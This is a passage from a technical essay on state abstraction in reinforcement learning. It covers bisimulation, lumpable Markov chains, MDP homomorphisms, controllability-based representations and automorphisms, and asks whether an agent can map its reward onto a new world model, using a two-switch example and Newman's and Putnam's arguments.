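The identity partition, at the other extreme, puts each state in its own block. It is always closed, because a block with one member can't contain two states that behave differently. It is also the only partition that is a bisimulation for every possible reward. A closed partition is a bisimulation for a given reward exactly when, for each action, the reward is constant on each block, and every reward is constant on a block of one state.

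The identity relation is safe because it merges nothing, but for the same reason it doesn't show which distinctions matter. Castro and colleagues similarly describe a metric that puts any two distinct states infinitely far apart as "completely uninformative", even though it satisfies the requirement that distances be at least as large as differences in value.

The identity partition also does not help to match two models, because an agent that keeps all four new states separate still has to decide which of them correspond to "on".

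### Seven closed partitions

The four states of the two-switch model can be divided into blocks in fifteen ways. Only action $a$ can rule any of them out. After action $b$, all four states are equally likely wherever the agent started, so every partition satisfies the transition condition for $b$.

Partitioning the states by whether the switches agree puts 00 and 11 in one block and 01 and 10 in the other. As before, action $a$ keeps the agent in its current block with probability 0.82, whichever state it starts from. The agent therefore enters the first block with probability 0.82 from 00 or 11, and with probability 0.18 from 01 or 10. These probabilities are equal for states in the same block, so the partition is closed. It still doesn't reproduce the old model, because the old switch keeps its state with probability 0.9, and this mismatch is the only reason the function that reads agreement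 failed earlier.

The partition that merges 00 with 01 and leaves 10 and 11 separate is not closed. Action $a$ leads from 00 to 10 with probability 0.09, since only the first switch has to flip, but from 01 to 10 with probability 0.01, since both do. Three other partitions merge two states that differ in one switch and keep the other two apart, and they fail in the same way. The four partitions that isolate one state and merge the other three also fail, as the one isolating state 11 did in the example with the missing action.

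Seven partitions are left. For each one, the last two columns of the table give a reward that makes it the coarsest bisimulation and the number of the fifteen possible starting partitions that lead to it under refinement.

| What the partition distinguishes | Blocks | A reward that leads to it | Starting partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four together | the same in every state | 1 |
| the first switch | 00, 01 / 10, 11 | 1 when the first is on | 1 |
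| the second switch | 00, 10 / 01, 11 | 1 when the second is on | 1 |
| whether the switches agree | 00, 11 / 01, 10 | 1 when they agree | 1 |
| how many are on | 00 / 01, 10 / 11 | 1 in state 11 only | 3 |
| which one is on, if only one is | 00, 11 / 01 / 10 | 1 in state 10 only | 3 |
| everything | 00 / 01 / 10 / 11 | 1 for the first switch plus 2 for the second | 5 |

In any model, each closed partition is the coarsest bisimulation for some reward. If every block has a different reward, refinement stops before its first split. So the dynamics can't rule out any closed partition as the one that suits an agent's values.

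The dynamics also don't rank the seven partitions, although an agent could add a rule that does. Preferring the fewest blocks selects the single block, and preferring the most detail selects the identity. Preferring features that change slowly would favour the individual switches over whether they agree, because under action $a$ each switch stays the same with probability 0.9, while whether they agree stays the same with probability 0.82. But that rule leaves the two switches tied, and it would mislead an agent that cares whether they agree. Requiring a partition to match the old model's probabilities leaves the same tie.

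### Lumping a Markov chain

Mathematicians studied closed partitions long before anyone applied them to decision problems. A Markov chain has states and transition probabilities but no actions or rewards. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, call a chain lumpable with respect to a partition if the sequence of blocks is itself a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities whatever the starting distribution. They prove that this holds exactly when all states in a block have the same probability of moving into each block, which is the condition for a closed partition with a single action. Someone who knows only the current block can then predict the next one as well as someone who knows the exact state.

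Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which is rainy, nice or snowy.

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Kemeny and Snell suppose that we are interested only in good and bad weather, which suggests lumping rain with snow. This lumping is valid because both lead to nice weather with probability 1/4. Nice weather can't be lumped with snow, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4. It can't be lumped with rain either, because snow follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a rainy day with probability 1/4.

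Here the dynamics allow only one partition between the two extremes. An agent might adopt it, but it groups rain with snow, so it would serve a skier who wants snow poorly. With a reward for snow alone, refinement starts with rain and nice weather grouped together, then separates them because they have different chances of snow, which leaves all three states distinct. Kemeny and Snell were interested in good and bad weather first, and then checked that the chain permitted that grouping.

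Later work on lumping excludes the extreme partitions by convention or looks for efficient ways to find the ones between them. *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) calls a chain lumpable only if some non-trivial partition passes. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) asks which partitions a given transition matrix allows, and notes that there are soon too many candidates to check one by one. Ten states already have 115,975 partitions. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses symmetry as a shortcut. A partition is closed if every state can be moved to any other state in its block by rearranging states within blocks without changing the transition probabilities. Swapping rain and snow in the table leaves these probabilities unchanged, and so does swapping the two switches, which is why the model can merge 01 with 10.

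Physicists use lumping to get from molecules to quantities they can measure. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, describes the Ehrenfest model, in which balls sit in two urns and at each step one randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. With two balls there are four states, and the same seven partitions are closed as for the switches. In both models, the probability of a transition depends only on how many of the two balls or switches change, and the probability of changing a particular one differs from the probability of changing both.

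Chakraborty follows the number of balls in an urn, which for two balls is the partition by how many are on. That choice is natural for studying how a gas spreads through a container. Someone who wanted to know where one particular ball was would choose a different partition, which the dynamics also allow.

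## What can take the reward's place?

Partition refinement needs some difference between states to start from. Rewards supply one, but other properties of states can too. We use "label" for any property that equivalent states must share. A reward is a numerical label that the agent wants to be high.

Most work on replacing the reward uses either an output that a designer picks as important or the agent's own influence over the world.

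### Declared outputs

Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, start from a controlled Markov process, which is an MDP without its reward. They add an output function $y$ that gives a value to each state and action, such as the location of a robot or the colour of a block. A homomorphism between two such processes has to satisfy the same transition equation as before, but in place of the reward equation it has to satisfy

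$$y'(f(s),\, g_s(a)) = y(s,a).$$

The smaller model then works for any reward of the form $r(y(s,a))$, where $r$ is a function from outputs to numbers. State-action pairs that the homomorphism merges have equal outputs, so they also have equal rewards, and the map is an ordinary MDP homomorphism for that reward. Optimal values therefore agree, by Ravindran's theorem. For example, a robot whose output is its location can use one small model to learn both to reach the kitchen and to avoid the stairs, but it can't rely on that model for a task that depends on its battery.

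Wolfe and Barto illustrate the reduction with a binary counter. The actions add 1 or subtract 1, and the output is the third bit from the right. With three bits there are eight states, from 000 to 111, and adding 1 to 111 gives 000. Refinement first separates the four states whose third bit is 0 from the four whose third bit is 1. It then separates 000 and 011 from 001 and 010, because a single action can change the third bit only in the first two. The other four states split in the same way, and no further splits are needed.

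| Block | Third bit | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001, 010 | 0 | 000, 011 | 001, 010 |
| 000, 011 | 0 | 100, 111 | 001, 010 |
| 100, 111 | 1 | 000, 011 | 101, 110 |
| 101, 110 | 1 | 100, 111 | 101, 110 |

Action 1 means "subtract" when the second bit is 0 and "add" when it is 1, so it always moves the counter towards the nearest change in the third bit. Without this renaming, all eight states would stay separate. For example, 001 and 010 couldn't be merged, because subtracting takes 001 to the edge of its group but leaves 010 inside. Extra bits to the left have no effect on the third bit, so a counter of any length shrinks to four states that record the third bit and how close it is to changing.

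### Ten tasks with one model

Wolfe and Barto tested the idea on a ten-bit counter, which has 1,024 states. Each action had a 0.2 probability of doing the opposite of what the agent chose. The output was the third and fourth bits together, and in each task the agent had to reach a particular setting of these two bits. It received a reward of 40 for doing so and −1 for every other step. The agent faced ten random tasks in a row, with 5,000 steps to learn each.

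The baseline was UTree, an earlier algorithm that groups states by how well the grouping predicts value. UTree built a new model for every task, while the output-based learner kept and extended the same one. Over 100 runs, the two reached similar peak performance. The output-based learner did worse for a while at the start of each of the first three or four tasks, as it explored more of the counter and its model grew. After that it could reuse the model for the remaining tasks. Its model had four or five more states than UTree's because it had to work for every task about those two bits. In 99 runs it found the smallest sufficient model, with 16 states. In the other run it fit noise and grew to 80 states.

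The experiment shows that one partition can serve a series of goals, given a good output function, but choosing that function is a separate problem. Wolfe and Barto write that the output singles out some aspect of the process "as being of interest for some reason", and they don't specify the reason in their definitions. They would like an agent to learn from a number of tasks which few outputs support most future tasks, but for now they rely on a designer to choose the outputs. An agent that could learn outputs from tasks would still be learning them from rewards.

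The choice of output affects which objects count as alike. In *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, Wolfe and Barto give two objects the same type if, for a given output, one small model can be used for both. Two blocks may therefore have the same type for tasks about location but different types for tasks about colour.

For the agent with two switches, an output would settle the matter at once. Let the old output be 1 when the old switch is on, and suppose a designer declares that the new output is 1 when the second new switch is on. Only one of the sixteen functions preserves outputs, and it is the one that reads the second switch. But the designer has then already said which new switch is the old one. If the agent instead defines the new output by translating the old one through $f$, the output equation holds for every $f$, exactly as the reward equation did. (Sensor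 readings differ in this respect, because both models make predictions about the same sensors.)

### More rewards need finer partitions

A single partition that works for every reward in a family must be a bisimulation for each reward. To find the coarsest such partition, we group states that have equal rewards for every action under every reward in the family, then refine that grouping.

Adding rewards to the family can split blocks of the coarsest partition but never merge them. Any partition that serves the larger family also serves the smaller one, so each of its blocks lies inside a block of the smaller family's coarsest partition. An empty family gives a single block, and the family of all rewards gives the identity partition.

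An output function is another way to state the same requirement. Given a family of rewards, let $y(s,a)$ be the list of rewards that its members assign to $s$ and $a$. A partition serves the family exactly when it is closed and preserves $y$.

| Rewards to serve in the two-switch model | Blocks in the coarsest partition |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 1 when the first switch is on | 2 |
| every reward that depends only on how many switches are on | 3 |
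| 1 when the first is on, and 1 when the second is on | 4 |
| all rewards | 4 |

The number of blocks needed depends less on how many rewards there are than on which states they distinguish. With two switches, infinitely many rewards depend only on how many switches are on, and the same three blocks work for all of them. But a single reward that gives 1 for the first switch being on and 2 for the second has a different value in each of the four states, so no states can be merged.

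An agent that can't decide between the four translated rewards for its new model, and wants to keep all four available, needs a partition that works for all of them. The four include a reward for the first switch and one for the second, so the coarsest such partition is the identity, which keeps every state separate. The agent can safely ignore a distinction between states only if it already knows that none of its candidate rewards depends on that distinction.

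### Value equivalence

The same trade-off governs how accurate a model has to be. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare models by what they imply about value. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

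is the expected reward for one step under $\pi$ plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every combination of the two.

Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. They also prove that if the rewards are known, and we use $m$ policies and $k$ functions that are independent in a suitable sense, the set of equivalent transition tables has dimension at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$. For two switches and two actions, the possible transition tables form a 24-dimensional set. With the policies "always $a$" and "always $b$", the bound is 16 for two functions, 8 for three and 0 for four.

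Researchers have used the principle mainly to train small models for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops it further as a way to leave out parts of the environment irrelevant to the task. The principle also underlies the training losses in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), which penalise a model for errors in predicted value. One of these losses is zero exactly when the model is value equivalent for the agent's current value estimate.

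In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask how many known rewards it takes to determine the dynamics from the values an agent assigns to its actions under each reward. They prove that in a finite world without chance, almost any single reward is enough, because almost every reward gives each state a different value. The exceptions include some ordinary goals, such as reaching one square in a maze. Two squares equally far from the goal have the same value, so the agent's values can't show which of them a move leads to. In a world with chance, the transition probabilities are the unknowns in a set of linear equations, and they prove that as many rewards as there are states suffice, again for almost every choice of rewards.

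In practice, far fewer can be enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, some with four goals about position and others with four about velocity. The world models they extracted from the two kinds of agent were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with different goals can therefore have almost the same world model, so an agent's goals could not be inferred from its model alone.

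Value equivalence compares two models with the same states and actions, so it doesn't itself translate anything. An agent whose new model has different states would first need a correspondence between the old states and the new ones.

### Features for rewards not yet known

Another line of work prepares an agent for rewards it will learn about later. Its basic tool is a feature map $\phi$ (unrelated to de Blanc's $\phi$), which describes each state by a list of numbers. The successor features of a state and action, as Lehnert and Littman (2019) define them in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, are the discounted totals of these numbers that the agent expects to accumulate under a given policy:

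$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s,\ a_1 = a\Big].$$

If the reward turns out to be a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = \phi(s)\cdot w$, then the value of the action under that policy is $\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$. The agent can compute this value without further experience.

The features act as a declared output, but they cover only weighted sums of the features, whereas Wolfe and Barto's output covers every function of that output. Suppose the features for the two switches are a constant 1, whether the first is on, and whether the second is on. These features distinguish all four states, but no weighted sum of them is 1 in state 11 and 0 in the other three. For the sum to be 0 in states 00, 01 and 10, all three weights must be zero, which makes it 0 in state 11 too.

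The limit remains in current systems, called behavioural foundation models, which train on experience without rewards and then produce a policy for whatever reward a user supplies. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) restates the guarantee that the policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) finds that learning the features by simply predicting those of the next state works about as well as more complicated methods, once a penalty stops the features from collapsing.

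*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) studies forward-backward representations, which compress the long-run visits of many policies into lists of $d$ numbers. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a finite model, an exact representation needs $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is eight for the two switches. If $d$ is smaller, some rewards make the error in the optimal values arbitrarily large. This is the numerical counterpart of the identity partition, since representing every reward exactly allows no compression. Approximations can still do well on the rewards people usually test. The paper's simplified method improved average performance on new rewards by 24 per cent across ten simulated control domains.

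### Controllability as a label

A designer has to choose an output function, and someone has to choose which rewards to prepare for. Using controllability instead seems to avoid these choices, because an agent can learn what it controls by acting at random and observing the results.

The usual method is inverse dynamics. Given two successive states $s$ and $s'$, the agent predicts which action it took between them. An encoder $\psi$ that keeps enough of each state to make this prediction will keep the position of the agent's body, for example, and can ignore clouds. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, require that the encoder lose nothing relevant to the prediction:

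$$P(a \mid \psi(s), \psi(s')) = P(a \mid s, s').$$

They then put this encoder where the reward stood in the definition of bisimulation. An equivalence relation is an action-bisimulation if any two related states $s$ and $t$ have the same encoding, $\psi(s) = \psi(t)$, and meet the transition condition of ordinary bisimulation. The corresponding distance is

$$d(s,t) = (1-c)\,\lVert \psi(s) - \psi(t) \rVert_1 + c\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[W_d\big(P(s,a,\cdot),\, P(t,a,\cdot)\big)\big],$$

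where $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. The average runs over all actions with equal weight, in place of the worst case in the reward-based distance.

The second term is needed because inverse dynamics covers only a single step. $\psi$ keeps a wall next to the agent because it affects what that step does, but can drop a wall five steps away. The second term restores the distant wall because the agent can reach states in which it matters. The definition alone would also accept an encoder that keeps everything, so Rudolph and colleagues add a training penalty on how much information the encoder keeps.

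The method was tested in four environments. In the first, the agent crosses a 15-by-15 grid among randomly placed obstacles. The second is a maze with simulated physics, the third is the same maze with video clips playing in the background, and the fourth, Habitat, uses 3D scans of real buildings. In each, the encoder first trained on random actions without rewards. The agent then learned to reach a goal for a reward, starting from that encoder and adjusting it further. The final scores for three of the environments follow; higher is better.

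| Training before the reward | Grid | Maze | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| action-bisimulation | −14.3 | −30.8 | 0.775 |
| predicting an action from successive states | −12.6 | −29.7 | 0.772 |
| predicting an action from states further apart | −49.4 | −127.9 | 0.737 |
| reconstructing the image | −13.9 | −128.4 | 0.138 |
| contrastive learning | −44.8 | −128.4 | 0.766 |
| none | −14.5 | −128.4 | 0.728 |

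Action-bisimulation does no better here than the single-step encoder it builds on, but the agent learns faster with it. This advantage is largest with video in the background, which slowed every other method much more. These results support the claim that controllability is a good filter for distractions.

These results are weaker evidence that controllability finds whatever a reward might depend on, because Rudolph and colleagues always put the goal at the centre of the image, and in Habitat they placed the camera directly above it. They explain that no action moves the goal, so an encoder trained without a task would otherwise have to learn the goal's location afterwards. Freed and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that concentrate on what the agent can affect.

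### Controllable states that inverse dynamics merges

An encoder trained on inverse dynamics can also lose information about things the agent does control. Rudolph and colleagues imagine a screen that displays the agent's last action in one corner. That corner is enough to predict every action, so training doesn't require the encoder to keep the agent's position.

Efroni and colleagues found a less contrived failure in their combination lock, where two secret sequences of actions earn different rewards. The first correct action of one sequence puts the agent on track A, the first correct action of the other puts it on track B, and any other action leads to a dead end. Inverse dynamics must separate these three outcomes because they follow different actions from the same starting state. After the second step, it has no such reason to separate the two tracks. The agent can reach the second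 state of each track only from the first state of that track, so the encoder never has to tell the two second states apart to work out which action the agent took.

If an agent merges the two states and looks for a single fixed sequence of actions to reach the merged state, it will reach only one of them. Efroni and colleagues prove that exploration based on inverse dynamics can miss a state this way, and the inverse-dynamics learner they trained had trouble telling these two states apart.

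Action-bisimulation partly fixes this. If the next correct action differs between the tracks, the action that keeps the agent on one track leads to a dead end from the other, so the transition condition separates the two states. At the end of the lock, no transitions remain to separate them, and an action-bisimulation may merge the last state of track A with the last state of track B, where the two sequences earn different rewards.

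### Rain and umbrellas

Efroni and colleagues divide a state into two parts. The endogenous part $c$ is what the agent's actions can influence, and the exogenous part $u$ changes by itself. The two parts evolve independently:

$$P(s,a,s') = P(c' \mid c, a)\; P(u' \mid u).$$

In their example, an agent walks through a park beside a pond. Its position is endogenous, while the ducks, the ripples and the sunlight are exogenous. Inverse dynamics drops the exogenous part completely. If the agent chooses its actions at random with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

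$$P(a \mid s,s') = \frac{P(c' \mid c,a)\,P(u' \mid u)}{\sum_b P(c' \mid c,b)\,P(u' \mid u)} = \frac{P(c' \mid c,a)}{\sum_b P(c' \mid c,b)}.$$

The factor for the ducks cancels. Rudolph and colleagues extend this to action-bisimulation, proving that if the encoder keeps only the minimum it needs, its representation contains no information about the exogenous part. The method is meant to discard things like the ducks, but the proof applies to anything the agent can't influence, including things it cares about.

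Suppose an agent decides each day whether to carry an umbrella the next day. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. The agent wants an umbrella when it rains and would rather not carry one when it is dry.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 1 | 0 |
| no umbrella | 0 | 1 |

The agent controls the umbrella but not the rain, so action-bisimulation keeps the rows of the table and merges the columns. This leaves two states, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", each containing one situation worth 1 and one worth 0. Since it rains on half of all days in the long run, averaging the rewards gives both states 0.5, and the agent becomes indifferent between them. An agent that ignores the weather has the right equipment on half of all days, while one that assumes tomorrow's weather will match today's and prepares for it has the right equipment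 on 80 per cent.

An MDP homomorphism that uses the reward also produces two states, but different ones. It merges the two situations worth 1 into one state and the two worth 0 into the other, and it renames the actions as "prepare for today's weather" and "prepare for the opposite". Both partitions are closed and have two blocks, but the one based on control records the umbrella and not whether it suits the day's weather.

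The agent would keep track of rain if rain changed the effects of its actions, for example by making the pavement slippery. It would then distinguish wet days from dry ones because the difference affects its walking, and this would happen to help with the umbrella too.

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this kind of case in small experiments. In one, the agent sees a 12-by-12 image with a corner patch that is either bright or dark. The patch changes at random, independently of the agent, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the patch. Pendharkar trained the same network with several objectives and then checked how well a simple classifier could read the patch from the result, with 50 per cent accuracy expected by chance.

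Training to predict actions gave a classifier score of 52 per cent, and three other objectives that predict without rewards gave 51 or 52. Reconstructing the image gave 100 per cent but preserved irrelevant features just as well. Adding a reward signal also gave 100 per cent and discarded the irrelevant features. Rewards on only 2 per cent of the agent's steps gave 77 per cent.

These are toy environments, designed to show that the failure exists, not how common it is. The patch was also both unpredictable and uncontrollable, so either property could have contributed to the failure. One of the predictive objectives recovered the patch as Pendharkar made it more predictable. The umbrella agent's weather is fairly predictable, so an encoder trained to predict the future might keep it. An encoder trained to predict actions would still drop it, because of the cancellation described above.

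The one exception was that predicting actions could preserve the patch if the training data came from a policy whose actions already depended on it. Similarly, someone who watches commuters take umbrellas on wet days can learn that rain matters, because the commuters already know that umbrellas keep them dry.

Efroni and colleagues handle rewards of this kind by using the controllable part only to find a set of policies that together reach every controllable state. If the reward turns out to depend on the exogenous part as well, a second stage learns from the full observations, using these policies to help it explore. This stage can recover the exogenous information that the first left out, but it needs the reward to do so.

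### Finding out what the agent controls

Later work mostly improves how agents separate what they can control from what they can't. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) points out that a method that only observes past behaviour can mistake a distractor for something controllable if the two vary together. It has the agent choose actions at random to break this link. For example, if an agent had always taken its umbrella in the rain, random actions would reveal that taking it had no effect on the weather. A more accurate test of control would therefore discard the rain more reliably. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns separate dynamics for the controllable and uncontrollable parts from images without rewards. It assumes that visual distractors belong to the uncontrollable part, which would also include rain.

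What an agent can control depends on its body as well as on the world. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a triangle that moves and turns on a plane. The agent controls nothing in one version, the triangle's position in another, and both position and rotation in the third. All three versions use images from the same visual world, so any change in the representation reflects the change in control. An agent that cared which way the triangle pointed would have the same reason to care in all three versions, but control would be a reason to encode the direction only in the third.

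The agent with two switches can control everything, so controllability again gives no basis for merging states. Under random actions, the probability that the agent took action $a$ is 0.76 if neither switch changed, 0.26 if one did and 0.04 if both did. To predict the action, the encoder must distinguish "no change" from every kind of change, so it can't merge any two states, and the only action-bisimulation on this model is the identity.

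Comparing the two models by their action predictions adds no evidence either. When actions are random, those predictions follow from the transition probabilities alone, by Bayes' rule. Swapping the two switches, or exchanging on and off, therefore leaves the predictions unchanged too.

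## Do the dynamics determine which states correspond?

Swapping the two switches does not change anything the agent can predict about its actions. The problem remains without the new model's extra switch, even in the easiest case, where the old and new models have the same number of states and identical dynamics. The agent then only has to work out which new name belongs to which old state. A perfect match always exists, but there may be several.

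### One correspondence for each automorphism

Let $f$ pair each new state with exactly one old state, and let $g_s$ pair up the actions available in the two. This correspondence preserves the dynamics if

$$P_{\text{old}}(f(s),\, g_s(a),\, f(t)) = P_{\text{new}}(s,a,t)$$

for all new states $s$ and $t$ and every action $a$. The equation needs no sum, because $f$ merges no states.

An automorphism $\sigma$ of the old model rearranges its states (and, where allowed, its actions) without changing any transition probability. If $f$ satisfies the equation, then the map from $s$ to $\sigma(f(s))$ does too, so each automorphism turns one valid correspondence into another.

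Given one valid correspondence $f$ from new states to old states, every valid correspondence is $f$ followed by an automorphism of the old model. To see this, suppose $h$ is also valid. From any old state, we can go back along $f$ to a new state and then forward along $h$ to an old one. Both steps preserve the dynamics, so the round trip is an automorphism of the old model, and $f$ followed by this automorphism is $h$. The number of valid correspondences therefore equals the number of automorphisms. The dynamics determine a unique correspondence exactly when the only automorphism is the identity, which maps every state to itself.

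Ravindran and Barto point out that the automorphisms of a model form a group, since composing two of them gives another automorphism and each has an inverse. Their automorphisms must also preserve rewards, so an agent loses no reward by treating the states an automorphism exchanges as equivalent. Without that condition, an automorphism can exchange a state the agent wants with one it doesn't.

### A corridor and its mirror image

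An agent in a corridor of four cells can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall.

| Cell | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

If actions must keep their names, the identity is the only automorphism, because cell 1 is the only cell where stepping left has no effect, cell 2 is the cell reached by stepping right from cell 1, and so on. If the agent may rename actions, the mirror image is also an automorphism. It swaps cell 1 with cell 4, cell 2 with cell 3, and left with right.

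Suppose the agent's goal in the old model is to be in cell 4, at the right end. The mirrored correspondence puts this goal at the left end in the new model. The agent will take the shortest route there and stay, as far from its real goal as possible. All its predictions will be correct, so it will never notice a mistake. The transition probabilities alone can't rule out the mirror image, but an agent can if it knows which of its commands is "left" in both models.

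### The eight automorphisms of two switches

For the two switches, keeping the names of the actions doesn't determine which states correspond. Action $b$ makes all four states equally likely, so any rearrangement of the states preserves its effects. Under action $a$, transitions that change neither switch, one switch or both have different probabilities, so an automorphism must preserve the number of switches in which two states differ. It can send 00 to any of the four states, and 01 to either of the two states that differ from the image of 00 in one switch. These choices determine where 10 and 11 go, so there are eight automorphisms. Each reverses neither switch, one switch or both, and may also swap the two switches.

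Reversing the switches in which two states differ turns one state into the other. Anything true of 00 based on the dynamics alone is therefore also true of 01, 10 and 11. No amount of experience with the actions would let the agent describe one state in a way that doesn't fit the other three.

The eight automorphisms also account for the four functions from the two-switch model to the single switch. Two of them, the identity and the reversal of the second switch, leave the function that reads the first switch unchanged, so composing that function with all eight gives each of the four functions twice.

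The same division tells us how many translated rewards the dynamics leave open when the two models have identical dynamics. Two correspondences give the same translated reward if they differ by an automorphism that preserves the old reward, so

$$\text{number of translated rewards} = \frac{\text{automorphisms of the old model}}{\text{automorphisms that also preserve its reward}}.$$

The next table applies this to an agent whose old model already had two switches.

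| Old reward | Automorphisms that preserve it | Translated rewards left open |
|---|---|---|
| the same in every state | 8 | 1 |
| 1 when the switches agree | 4 | 2 |
| 1 when the first switch is on | 2 | 4 |
| 1 in state 11 only | 2 | 4 |
| 1 for the first switch plus 2 for the second | 1 | 8 |

The dynamics determine the translated reward only if every automorphism preserves the old reward. In the corridor, an agent that wants to be at either end has such a reward, so it can use the mirrored correspondence safely. With two switches, only an agent that is indifferent between all states has such a reward.

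### Newman's objection

Philosophers have argued for a century about how much structure alone can determine. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can learn only the structure of the external world from physics, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or relations are in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing. Given a structure and as many objects as it has places, we can assign one object to each place however we like and define a relation that holds between two objects whenever the structure links their places. So to claim only that some relation with this structure exists is to claim little more than that there are enough objects.

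Newman's argument carries over to world models if the new transition probabilities are free to be chosen. Take four new states and any of the 24 ways of pairing them with the four old ones. If we define

$$P_{\text{new}}(s,a,t) = P_{\text{old}}(f(s),\, a,\, f(t)),$$

the pairing preserves the dynamics by construction. All 24 pairings are then valid, and the old model's structure tells us only that there are four states.

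But the agent learned the new transition probabilities from experience and can't change them to suit a pairing. Given these probabilities, only eight of the 24 pairings work for the switches. For the corridor, two work if the agent may rename actions and one if it may not. Newman's objection therefore fails against the dynamics, except where automorphisms leave more than one pairing possible.

The objection succeeds against the reward condition, which excluded no map because the agent could define the new reward to fit any of them. Russell's claim has little content for the same reason.

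### Putnam's permutation argument

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argues that the truth of whole sentences can't determine what their words refer to. If we permute all the objects in the world and reinterpret each word to apply to the replacements of the objects it used to apply to, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam describes a reinterpretation on which, in some circumstances, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees, yet "a cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same situations as before.

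We can do the same to the two-switch model by swapping 01 with 11 and leaving 00 and 10 alone. If we rearrange the table of transition probabilities to match, it still describes the model correctly. But it is a different table, because the probability of going from 00 to 11 under action $a$ is now 0.09 instead of 0.01. The only rearrangements of the states that leave the table unchanged are again the eight automorphisms.

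Putnam anticipated this kind of answer. He replied that saying "probability" must refer to the real probabilities only adds another sentence, which can be reinterpreted like the rest. David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a constraint on reference works by being satisfied, whether or not anyone states it. He also argued that some properties and relations are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural.

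Lewis's answer is easier to defend for an agent than for a language. The agent's planning program chooses actions by multiplying the entries of the table by values, so it might act differently with a different table. How the program works determines which numbers are the transition probabilities, so the agent doesn't need a theory of reference to hold them fixed. But nothing in the program determines which new state the old word "on" refers to, and Putnam's problem remains for that word because of the automorphisms.

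### Are rich models symmetric?

One could object that toy examples exaggerate the problem, since a detailed model of the real world would rarely have an exact symmetry. A finite table of transition probabilities drawn independently from a continuous range would, with probability 1, have no exact symmetry. An automorphism that moves state $s$ to state $t$ requires the probability of staying in $s$ under some action to equal the probability of staying in $t$ under the matching action. Two such draws are equal with probability 0, and there are only finitely many rearrangements to rule out.

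Even partial irregularity in the dynamics helps narrow the candidates. Suppose each switch, old or new, turned on with probability 0.1 under action $a$ but turned off with probability 0.2. This would rule out the two functions that reverse a switch, leaving only two candidates.

Unlike random tables, physical models often contain many identical parts, such as electrons, and their laws often treat all directions alike. In *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) extend MDP homomorphisms to continuous states and actions partly for this reason. Their example is a system with spherical symmetry, which has infinitely many automorphisms because every rotation preserves the dynamics. An agent that replaces everyday objects with particles in its model may well end up with a more symmetric model.

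Even when the new model is asymmetric, several candidate maps to the old model can remain if the old model is simpler. If we add a lamp to the two-switch model that shows the position of the first switch one step late, swapping the switches is no longer an automorphism, because only the first switch controls the lamp. But the old model had no lamp, so the function that reads the first switch and the function that reads the second both still preserve its dynamics. The lamp therefore doesn't determine which switch corresponds to the old one.

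More detail can also add candidates. Suppose the new model has $n$ switches, and write $+1$ for on and $-1$ for off. After action $a$, the expected value of a switch is 0.8 times its current value, and the expected value of a product of $k$ different switches is $0.8^k$ times the current product. Every function of the switches is a weighted sum of such products and a constant. A function that behaves like the old switch must have an expected value after $a$ of 0.8 times its current value, so it must be a weighted sum of single switches. It must also take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, so it must be one switch or its negative. This leaves $2n$ functions, or 200 for a hundred switches.

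### Symmetries that almost hold

A near-symmetry may be more dangerous than an exact one, because it gives the agent a unique answer that depends on tiny differences. Suppose the second new switch flips under action $a$ with probability 0.11, while the first new switch and the old switch flip with probability 0.10. Only the first new switch (or its reverse) matches the old one exactly.

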